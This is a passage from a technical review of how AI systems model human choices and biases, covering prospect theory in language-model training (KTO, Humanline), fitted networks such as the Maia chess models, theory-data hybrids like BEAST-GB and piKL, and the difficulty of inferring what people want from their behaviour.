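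In other trials, the robot used prospect theory together with the Boltzmann rule. It correctly predicted the stable tower and picked up a cup that helped build it. The ten participants finished faster with this version, and the robot arm moved a shorter distance.

Prospect theory needed data from the task to make the right prediction. With the typical parameter values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the unstable tower scores about 15.7 and the stable one about 14.0, because people give too much weight to a 20% chance. Kwon and colleagues got the right prediction by fitting the parameters to people's choices between the towers. They measured accuracy on the same choices, which favours the model with more parameters, but the faster teamwork is separate evidence that the model was useful.

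In a driving survey, 30 people chose whether to stop at a yellow light or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was the better bet. Prospect theory predicted these choices better than the Boltzmann rule, but the two models were about equally accurate when stopping was the best choice. When one option was much better, people chose it 93% of the time, so modelling attitudes to risk matters most when the options are close.

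### Training language models with prospect theory

Some researchers use prospect theory to train language models. A common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only single answers marked as good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and it scores answers with a curve based on prospect theory's value function:

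value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(b × (r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(b × (z₀ − r))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. r measures how much more likely the model is to give the answer than an earlier copy of it was, and the reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own answers. The constant b sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad answers. Training increases the total value, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

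KTO matched or outperformed DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one model, switching from DPO to KTO raised the score on a set of math problems from 40% to 53.5%. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's.

When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

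This is better evidence for an S-shaped curve than for building in human biases. The standard version of KTO gives good and bad answers equal weight, so it does not include loss aversion. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved the weight on good answers, the reasoning score fell to 30.5%. The curve may help for a reason unrelated to psychology. It is almost flat at both ends, so answers whose labels conflict strongly with what the model has learned have little effect on training, and some of those labels are probably wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

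In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added the other part of prospect theory, the weighting of probabilities. They wanted to explain why language models usually improve more when they train on their own newly generated answers (online training) than on a fixed set of answers (offline training), though online training takes much more computing time. They argue that newly generated answers are closer to what people perceive the model as likely to produce.

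They modified offline training in two ways to imitate this. The first change regularly updates the reference model, an earlier copy of the model being trained. The second, called clipping, limits how far the probability of each word or word fragment can differ between the two models in the training calculation.

On instruction-following tasks, ordinary online training had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, and the modified offline methods closed this gap. One of them ran more than six times as fast as its online equivalent. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rose from about 15% to 25%, and that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined online training with the new method. On mathematics problems, the modified method matched online training's 59% accuracy while generating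 new answers 64 times less often.

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy, but Liu and colleagues needed clipping, the part that represents distorted perceptions of probability, to close the rest of the gap. They assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's answers in the same way as those of monetary gambles, but did not test this.

### When the list of biases is incomplete

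Chan and colleagues argue that a system can benefit from a built-in model of human bias even if the model is incomplete or approximate. The main objection to such models is that nobody knows the full list of human biases, and the paper accepts that people have a mix of them, including "some yet to be discovered". But leaving out every bias is also an assumption, because it treats all errors as random. In the paper's simulations, this assumption often did more harm than a rough model of the right bias.

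Evans and colleagues write each type of planner as a short computer program, so designers can extend the list of biases fairly easily by changing a few lines. Their system also estimates how noisy the person's choices are. If none of the stated biases fits the behaviour, this estimate will rise, which designers can take as a sign that the list is incomplete.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a bias influenced each piece of human feedback. When the probability is high, they lower β for that piece, which reduces its effect on training. Their method doesn't need a separate formula for each bias.

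They tested this on simulated feedback in which three out of four judgements were biased. The resulting model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for a model trained with a fixed β. But the method worked only for biases the judge could recognise. Results improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias it identified with over 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time.

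Combinations of biases are harder to model. Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person only one bias, but a student who hands in work late may have both underestimated how long it would take and put off starting. A system that models only the planning fallacy would attribute the whole delay to a bad estimate. It might then recommend an earlier start, which the student would also put off.

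## The case for fitting the model to observed behaviour

To predict when a student will hand in a paper, a model with irrationality built in needs a formula for each cause of delay. A fitted model can learn to predict lateness using only a record of when the student started and finished earlier papers, without separating the causes.

Supporters say the main advantage of fitted models is that they don't need a list of biases, since no such list is complete, while recorded behaviour reflects every bias that affected it. Theorists also disagree about the known biases. According to a commentary quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, a research funder, prospect theory has dozens of rivals, with little agreement on which is best.

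### From recorded choices to predictions

Researchers first record situations together with what people did in them. In chess, for example, the situation is the position on the board and the action is the move. They then train a network by behaviour cloning, usually with a measure of error called cross-entropy loss:

loss for one choice = −ln(probability the model gave to the action the person took)

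Suppose a model gives road A a probability of 80% and road B a probability of 20%:

the commuter takes road A: loss = −ln 0.8 = 0.22

the commuter takes road B: loss = −ln 0.2 = 1.61

Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible. For a commuter who takes road A eight times and road B twice, a model that gives road A a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50. The loss would be 0.93 at 99% and 0.69 at 50%. It is lowest at 80%, so training pushes the model towards the frequencies in the data. If road B is a mistake, the model learns to assign that mistake a 20% probability.

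Finally, researchers test the network on people or problems they kept out of training, to check that it has not just memorised its training data.

If nothing in the record distinguishes the commuter's days on road B from the days on road A, even a perfect model cannot predict more than 80% of the trips or bring the average loss below 0.50. This limit is the noise ceiling. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) defines it as the best prediction anyone could achieve given the randomness in people's responses. Researchers can estimate it by asking people the same question several times. Without repeated answers, they can use the accuracy of the best available network as a rough guide.

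Oh and Gobet took the second approach. They trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, the data other researchers had used to train Centaur, a much larger model. In one small model, training cut the average loss on held-out participants from 0.731 to 0.528, so the typical probability it assigned to people's actual choices rose from about 48% to 59%. A model 23 times larger, trained in the same way, lowered the loss by only another 0.019.

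Models of such different sizes probably perform alike because they are close to the best possible performance. But they share a training method, which Oh and Gobet acknowledge may miss some patterns.

### Choices between gambles

For a long time, researchers had too little data to test neural networks fairly. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) attributed machine learning's slow progress in predicting choices to this shortage, and presented a first dataset of over 240,000 judgements. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, then used 9,831 problems from this dataset, known as choices13k. That was over 30 times as many problems as in the largest earlier dataset. In each problem, participants chose between two gambles, and the experimenters paid them according to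 one of their choices, picked at random.

Peterson and colleagues trained several networks on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others. The networks differed in how much theory restricted them.

The most restricted network followed expected utility theory. It multiplied the value of each payoff by its probability, but learned from the data how people value payoffs. It correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose in 81.4% of problems. A second network also learned how people weight probabilities, as in prospect theory, and reached 82.3%. A third could combine payoffs and probabilities in any way, as long as it valued each gamble separately. It improved on the second network by more than the second had improved on the first. The last network was unrestricted and considered both gambles together. It reached 84.8%, and this step brought the largest improvement.

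The percentages are close together partly because they only reflect which gamble was more popular. Peterson and colleagues mainly compared models by how well they predicted the share of people choosing each gamble, which also shows whether a model predicts a narrow or a large majority.

The ranking of the models depended on the amount of data. With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, theories written by researchers beat the networks. The best of these theories was BEAST, which combines average payoffs with four kinds of mental simulation. As the data grew, the unrestricted network overtook it. The network based on expected utility needed only a quarter of the data to beat every value curve that theorists had proposed. The modern version of prospect theory did better than the simpler one on small datasets, which may explain its popularity, but slightly worse on the full dataset.

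The success of the last network showed that people value a gamble differently depending on the alternative. To find out why, Peterson and colleagues let the value of each payoff depend on different parts of the problem. Including the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only a little, but including those in the competing gamble helped a great deal. The results suggest that for most people, the value of $20 depends on whether the other gamble could pay $5 or $100. Standard prospect theory gives $20 the same value in both cases, and a Boltzmann model with fixed values makes the same error.

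The core results held in a second dataset of 1,000 problems with new participants. Some of the patterns may still be specific to this kind of experiment, since *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found signs that the choices in choices13k were unusually noisy.

### Using networks to improve readable theories

One objection is that a network of this kind explains nothing. It may predict that 70% of people will choose a gamble, but a psychologist cannot tell why from its thousands of learned numbers. Supporters reply that researchers can use the network as a benchmark for theories that people can understand.

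Raw choices are a poor test of a theory, because a wrong prediction may mean that the theory is flawed or that the person slipped. A network trained on many choices averages out the slips, so researchers can compare the theory with the network instead. If the theory gives an option a 50% chance of being chosen and the network gives it 90%, the theory is probably missing something. If both give it 90% and the person picks another option, the person probably slipped. Researchers call this method scientific regret minimisation. Oh and Gobet describe its use on 82.8 million moves in the game four-in-a-row, where the network revealed systematic failures in a model of limited search that researchers could not have found from the raw data alone. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) applies a similar procedure to moral dilemmas and produces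 a model that is accurate and simple enough to interpret.

Peterson and colleagues used their own network in this way and found that prospect theory did worst when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when people had to weigh a likely loss against high uncertainty. They then built a readable model with two value curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that shows loss aversion. It also has two probability weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities almost unchanged and one that inflates small ones. The model learns which mixture to use for each problem, and assumes a fixed rate of error when one gamble is clearly better.

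This model predicted the majority's choice in 84.2% of problems, almost as many as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. Its results suggest that loss aversion and the overweighting of small chances are real but appear mainly in certain kinds of problem. The size and spread of the payoffs best predicted whether loss aversion appeared.

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) did the same for choices that depend on what someone else will do. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people in 2,416 games. In each game, two players each chose between two options, and their payoffs depended on both choices. Participants met a new opponent every time and did not see the results until the end, so the data reflect how people approach an unfamiliar game rather than how they learn.

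Zhu and colleagues scored each theory by how much of the gap between random guessing and a neural network it closed. The Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds perfectly to the other, closed 24%. A model of players who think one step ahead, dislike risk and make random mistakes closed 82% with the same settings for every game. When small neural networks adjusted those settings to each game, the score rose to 97%.

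Most of the improvement came from letting the noise vary between games. A version that does this but assumes everyone thinks exactly two steps ahead scored 96%. It uses the Boltzmann rule with a different β for each game. If one option is better by 2 units, a player chooses it 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 65% of the time when β is 0.3.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that predicted its noise, such as how many steps of reasoning it takes to solve and how hard its trade-offs are. They combined these into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less certain that they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are modest, but people's choices also depended less on the payoffs in more complex games, as the index predicted.

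Researchers cannot count on finding a readable model every time. Reichman and colleagues discuss a rule that a car buyer might follow, which is to accept any car with enough features from a private list. Working out the list from the buyer's decisions is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to do it efficiently. A rule that predicts the decisions by giving each feature a weight of any size is much easier to find, but its weights may not reveal which features are on the list. However, NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and researchers did find readable models for both gambles and simple games that were almost as accurate as the network.

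### Predicting human moves in chess

Chess provides a much larger test, because online platforms record every move and rate every player. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained Maia, a set of nine networks, on games from the platform Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a single rating band, and the bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. Maia's design came from AlphaZero, a program that learned to win by playing against itself, but Maia learned to predict the moves people would make.

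The researchers tested Maia on about 500,000 positions from each rating band, leaving out opening moves and moves made in a hurry. Each of the five Maia networks reported in detail predicted between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves exactly in the band where it did best. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached at most 46%, and the traditional engine Stockfish reached 33 to 41%.

The comparison with Stockfish also tests a simple built-in model of bounded rationality, in which weak players are like strong ones who search fewer moves ahead. Chess platforms often weaken an engine by limiting its search in this way, so that ordinary players have a chance of winning. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted players' moves better than the weakened ones at almost every level, whereas the model implies that the weakened versions should be better at predicting weak players. Limiting the search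 made the engine lose more often, but not by making the mistakes people make.

This is evidence against one crude rule, not against richer models of limited planning such as the one for four-in-a-row.

Each of Maia's networks was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. The networks also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did in almost every comparison. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, Maia shows common human biases, though its designers never specified any.

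*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account. Its predictions change more smoothly with skill. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. This would matter to a chess tutor, since students who learn a move at one level rarely forget it at the next.

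*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast games. ALLIE, a model from another research group, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| ALLIE, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

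A later model, *UniMaia* (2026), takes written instructions about how to play.

Maia-3 improved most on strong players. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%, which Monroe and colleagues attribute to inconsistent play. But some of this inconsistency may only reflect information the model was not given. When they gave a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions along with the current one, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain coming from weaker players. Some moves that looked random were therefore predictable from earlier ones. The limit that noise sets on accuracy depends on the information the model is given, so better records can raise it.

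A network can also predict a person's mistake without making it for the same reason. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for a weak player and the best move for a strong one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal calculations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player's rating. When the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

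Maia-2 therefore still detects most threats when it imitates a beginner, while a real beginner may not notice them at all. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that the network's overall assessment of a position became clearer at higher ratings, so the result may not apply to less clearly defined knowledge. A tutor who used Maia-2 to work out what a student knows could still be misled, even if the model predicted all the student's moves.

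### How much data fitting takes

The other common objection is that fitted models need too much data. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the curves of prospect theory from the choices of 25 students, while the networks learned from far larger datasets.

| Study | Behaviour | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | Choices between gambles | 9,831 problems |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two-player games | 93,460 decisions |
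| Oh and Gobet | 160 psychology experiments | 10.7 million choices |
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | Chess | 12 million games for each of nine networks |
| Tang and colleagues | Chess | 169 million games |

These amounts of data are less of an obstacle when people already leave records, as they do when they play games online or use a navigation app. Adding more data also brings diminishing returns. When Oh and Gobet doubled their training data four times, the improvement in their largest model's loss shrank from 0.016 with the first doubling to 0.008 with the last.

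A new user does not have to supply all this data, because designers can train a model on many people and then adjust it to one person. Peterson and colleagues did this with their mixed model, and its squared error on individuals' choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted in the same way. Monroe and colleagues describe a version of Maia that learns a player's habits from a few games by starting from similar players.

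The objection is much stronger when few records exist, as with a new kind of household robot. The review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) concludes that machine learning predicts human decisions better than psychological theory does when there is enough data, but that adding theory is likely to improve the predictions.

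## The case for combining theory with data

A new kind of household robot would have too few records of people's behaviour to fit a model. A theory of choice could make predictions from the first day, but its errors would persist no matter how much behaviour the robot recorded. Supporters of hybrid models want to use theory to structure the model where data are scarce, and to correct the theory with data where it is wrong.

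In *Combining theory and data to predict and explain human decisions* (2024), the psychologist Tom Griffiths describes three ways to do this. Researchers can use a theory to train a network before it sees human data, use the theory to restrict what the network can learn, or use an unrestricted network to find the theory's mistakes. Peterson and colleagues did the last two with their networks for predicting people's choices between gambles. Some other hybrids pass a theory's predictions to a learning algorithm, and others plan ahead while staying close to what people usually do.

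### Theory as an input

BEAST, the theory that beat the networks when data on gambles were scarce, stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, give its rule for choosing between two options. A person prefers A to B if:

(average payoff of A − average payoff of B) + (mean imagined payoff of A − mean imagined payoff of B) + noise > 0

The person gets the imagined payoffs by picturing a few outcomes of each option, using one of four "sampling tools" each time. The table shows the tools applied to the two problems in which Kahneman and Tversky's participants switched from the smaller prize to the larger one.

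| Tool | What the person imagines | 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | An outcome drawn with its stated probability | 4,000 ahead by 200 on average | 4,000 ahead by 50 on average |
| Uniform | An outcome drawn as if all were equally likely | 3,000 ahead by 1,000 on average | 4,000 ahead by 500 on average |
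| Pessimistic | The worst outcome | 3,000 ahead by 3,000 | Tie |
| Sign | Only whether the outcome is a gain, a loss or nothing | Favours 3,000 | Slightly favours 3,000 |

In the first problem, three of the tools favour the sure payment, the pessimistic one most strongly. In the second, both options can pay nothing, so the pessimistic tool no longer favours one over the other, and the uniform tool now favours the larger prize. BEAST can therefore account for the switch without prospect theory's value curve or probability weights.

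*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the standard settings, which are the same for every experiment. Each simulated person imagines one to three outcomes per option and, on average, uses a biased tool about half the time. The person also imagines both options under similar luck, so the appeal of one depends on what the other would have paid. Peterson and colleagues used networks to find the same kind of dependence in the data.

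Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, combine BEAST with gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees in the resulting model, BEAST-GB, receive the description of the problem, features based on the theory (such as how often one option would turn out better than the other), and BEAST's own prediction, which Plonsky and colleagues call a "foresight". If BEAST predicts that 60% of people will choose an option, but 75% do so in problems of a certain type, the trees can learn to raise the prediction for that type and leave the others unchanged.

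BEAST-GB won a 2018 competition to predict people's choices between gambles. Entrants had 210 problems to train on, and the organisers revealed the 60 test problems only after the deadline. In an earlier version of their paper, Plonsky and colleagues (2019) score each model by the number of people whose average choices would predict the next person's choices equally well. BEAST-GB scored 23.7, so researchers would have to observe about 24 people to predict better than the model did. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20.

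The learning layer added little in this competition. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, and the difference from the winner was not statistically significant. The winner's predictions also correlated at 0.96 with BEAST's. Plonsky and colleagues count this similarity as an advantage, because people can usually explain the hybrid's predictions from the theory.

The case for the learning layer is stronger on larger datasets. On two of them, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted behaviour in new experimental settings better than direct extrapolation from the behaviour observed in other settings.

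Another option is to use data to tune the theory itself. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, 2024) presents a version of BEAST whose parts an algorithm can tune as it would tune a neural network. On the largest public dataset of such choices, the tuned theory was about as accurate as deep neural networks and more accurate than the original BEAST, and researchers could still see why it made a given prediction.

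### Theory as a starting point

To build BEAST-GB's features, someone has to take the theory apart by hand. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) found a way to skip this step, which works as follows:

1. Generate a large number of new problems, in this case about 100,000 pairs of gambles.
2. Use BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble.
3. Train a neural network to reproduce those predictions.
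4. Continue training on real choices, changing the network only slightly at each step so that it does not lose what it learned from BEAST.

They tested this on a 2015 competition with only 150 problems. A network trained on the human data alone was typically wrong by about 27 percentage points (the square root of its mean squared error). BEAST was wrong by about 10 points, and the network trained first on BEAST by about 7. On the 2018 competition, the same method had a typical error of 6.9 points, compared with 7.5 for BEAST-GB. This improvement is weaker evidence than the competition result, since the test problems were public by then and the researchers had compared about 20,000 network settings.

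The benefit shrinks as human data accumulate. On choices13k, the large dataset of gambles, a network that started from BEAST had a typical error of about 13 points after training on 1% of the available problems, or roughly a hundred, compared with about 20 points for a network that started from random settings. With all the training data, both had an error of 9.7 points. This fits the view that theory mainly makes up for missing data. But BEAST-GB kept an advantage on large datasets, perhaps because its trees can use BEAST's prediction for every problem, while further training can overwrite a network's starting point.

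The method also works with other theories. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) apply it to how people learn concepts in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*. In one of their four case studies, participants see some numbers from 1 to 100 produced by a hidden computer program and judge which others it might produce. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, a participant could reasonably expect 20 but not 53, since the program seems to produce multiples of 10.

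The theory in this case is a Bayesian model that gives each of 5,084 possible rules a prior probability and updates these probabilities as numbers appear. Lake and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 examples generated from the model, and then on human judgements about 178 sets of numbers. On new sets, this hybrid's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on the human data. The hybrid also predicted best in the other three case studies.

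Given the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns a 53% probability to the rule "multiples of 6", which most people miss or find unconvincing. Training the network on human data corrected this by making it rely more on simpler patterns, such as even numbers and numbers with the same last digit.

To test whether the network was necessary, Lake and colleagues also fitted the Bayesian model directly to the human data, using over 500,000 adjustable numbers. This achieved about four fifths of the hybrid's improvement in fit. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting to people, and a smaller part came from the network's freedom to depart from the theory's form. Few Bayesian models are simple enough to fit directly, so the network is often the only practical option.

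### Planning close to human behaviour

In games, the theory can be a planner that searches for good moves. A planner alone makes moves people would not make, while a network that only imitates people often plays worse than they do. For example, the strongest of the original Maia networks was trained on games by chess players rated about 1900, but it plays hundreds of rating points below that level.

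Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine the two with a method called piKL. They first train a policy on human games by behaviour cloning. A planner then looks for the policy with the highest score, where:

score = expected value − λ × KL(new policy ‖ human policy)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

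KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a))

Here, π(a) is the new policy's probability for action a, τ(a) is the human policy's, and the sum covers all actions. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical, and grows as the new policy favours actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets how much this difference counts. For a single decision with known values, the best policy is:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(value of a / λ)

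If the human policy gives every action the same probability, piKL becomes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. So piKL is the Boltzmann rule plus a learned tendency towards the actions people usually take.

Suppose people in a certain position play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but A wins 50% of games and B wins 60%. With λ = 1, the planner multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.1 / 1), or about 1.1, and so plays B about 11% of the time, almost as rarely as people do. With λ = 0.02, it multiplies the odds by exp(0.1 / 0.02), or about 148, and plays B about 94% of the time. Its policy then diverges from the human policy by about 1.96. Multiplying this by 0.02 gives a penalty of only 0.04, which is smaller than the 0.08 increase in the chance of winning. At λ = 1, the penalty for the same change would be 1.96, far more than the gain.

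For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard search method that balances value against a human policy in a similar way. In chess, search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated 1100. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The models with search also won more than 85% of their games against the imitation models.

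These results qualify the earlier evidence from chess. Maia's developers found that adding search with an ordinary engine's settings made Maia's predictions much worse. Jacob and colleagues improved them by keeping the search closer to the human policy. The larger gain for strong players makes sense if they plan further ahead.

Diplomacy is a harder test because seven players move at the same time and must cooperate as well as compete. Jacob and colleagues used a version without messages between players. For each player, their agent considered up to 30 moves that the human policy rated as likely. It estimated the value of each combination of moves, then looked for a set of policies in which every player balanced value against staying close to the human policy.

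With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. Staying somewhat close to human play also made the agent stronger than search alone: with λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the KL term and was about 6% more accurate at predicting human moves. An agent that had learned only by playing against itself predicted 29% of human moves.

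Those matches were all between programs, but later agents based on piKL also played people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) entered two versions of an agent called Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Both averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games. Cicero, an agent from Meta that also negotiates in ordinary language, scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league that year.

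### Do hybrids inherit the faults of both parents?

A hybrid could have both the theory's wrong assumptions and the quirks of the data used to correct it. Plonsky and colleagues tested how much a poor theory matters by giving a random forest, a standard learning algorithm, the predictions of one theory at a time. The table uses the competition's measure, which is the number of people whose average choice would predict as well as the model.

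| Theory | Theory alone | Theory with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with random errors | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory without random errors | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic, in which people make no trade-offs | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The algorithm corrected part of every theory's error and helped the worst ones most, but even then no other theory came close to BEAST. The comparison is not quite even, because BEAST had also learned from additional kinds of problem. Still, with only 182 problems for training, the choice of theory mattered more than adding the algorithm.

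An early hybrid had a similar problem. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), by Noti, Levi and colleagues, describes a model that reproduced all 14 known anomalies in the 2015 competition. The model beat every entry not derived from BEAST, but ranked below BEAST and its variants.

When Agassi and Plonsky compared BEAST with 58 other models on data from many experiments, it did poorly on gambles that involved only gains. The standard version gives average payoffs half the weight in every decision, and people's choices in these experiments departed from average payoffs more than that allows. Most of the failures came from experiments designed to show how the set of questions changes people's choices. A more flexible version did much better and ranked tenth on these gambles. Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST can be a useful anchor for a hybrid even where it predicts poorly alone,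 so a learning layer can correct at least some of these faults.

Training on human data can also make a model less accurate on choices collected in a different setting. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues tested a network trained first on BEAST and then on the laboratory choices from the 2015 competition. The human data cut the mean squared error on the laboratory test problems from BEAST's 0.0098 to 0.0053. On choices13k, which came from online participants, the same network had an error of 0.0277, slightly worse than BEAST's 0.0253.

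In the opposite direction, starting from theory reduced the error somewhat. A network that started from BEAST and was then trained on the online choices had an error of 0.0138 on the laboratory test problems, compared with 0.0194 for a network trained on those choices without starting from BEAST. But BEAST alone did better than both. Designers who expect people to behave differently in a new setting should therefore test the original theory alongside the hybrid.

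In piKL, if λ is too low, the planner makes moves that weak players would not find. In chess, with the weakest pull towards human play, accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated 1100 fell from 51.1% to 47.4%. If λ is high, the planner keeps people's common mistakes. At any setting, piKL never chooses an action to which the human policy gives zero probability, however good the action is. This is reasonable in a model that predicts people, but it would be a fault in an assistant meant to suggest moves they had overlooked.

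Games also make it easy to keep the two parts of piKL separate. The rules define what counts as winning, which gives the planner the players' goal, so only their habits have to come from data. A household robot has no such rules, so it would have to infer both what people want and how they usually act from the same behaviour.

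## Whether behaviour can separate what people want from the mistakes they make

Suppose a household robot watches someone who washes the dishes every evening and never leaves them in the sink. To help, the robot needs to know what the person wants. At least three explanations fit the record:

| Explanation | Value of washing | Value of leaving the dishes | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
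| Wants clean dishes and chooses well | 1 | −1 | Takes the better action |
| Wants dirty dishes and always errs | −1 | 1 | Takes the worse action |
| Wants nothing and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Washes, whatever the values are |

All three predict that the person will wash the dishes tomorrow, but they imply different ways to help. Under the first, the robot should wash the dishes itself. Under the second, it should leave them dirty, and under the third, it makes no difference whether the robot washes them.

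Armstrong and Mindermann gave a one-line proof that observation alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation would not help.

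Hedging does not help much either. In the example, a robot that makes the wrong choice ends up 2 points below the best result. A robot that tosses a coin ends up 1 point below on average, whether the person wants clean dishes or dirty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever a robot does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

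Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one that remains even if the observer knows that the person follows the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a reward function gives a bonus for entering a room and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when the person leaves. The bonus does not change which action is best, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether it exists. Observers can resolve ambiguities of this kind by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work when the person's rationality is also in doubt.

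### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Someone who wants dirty dishes and fails every night sounds far-fetched, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Any explanation that fits has to generate the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.
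2. The habit explanation is that shortest program plus a line stating that nothing has value. It is therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Another explanation is almost as short. It gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This person is perfectly rational and wants every act for its own sake, including every apparent slip.
4. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few symbols. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally short.
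5. A sensible explanation also has to state which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to separate the effect from the person's real taste for chocolate, while the habit explanation only has to reproduce the prices.

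A system that prefers short programs may therefore choose the habit explanation, and has no good way to choose between a sensible explanation and its opposite. Penalising slow programs does not solve this, because the habit explanation runs about as fast as any program that generates the behaviour.

The first four steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fifth is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. If the behaviour really does come from goals and biases, a sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate it. The habit explanation would then have to contain the same goals and biases in another form. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence is mostly that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. This suggests that a sensible explanation depends partly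 on who is judging, but it does not show that the explanation is longer than necessary.

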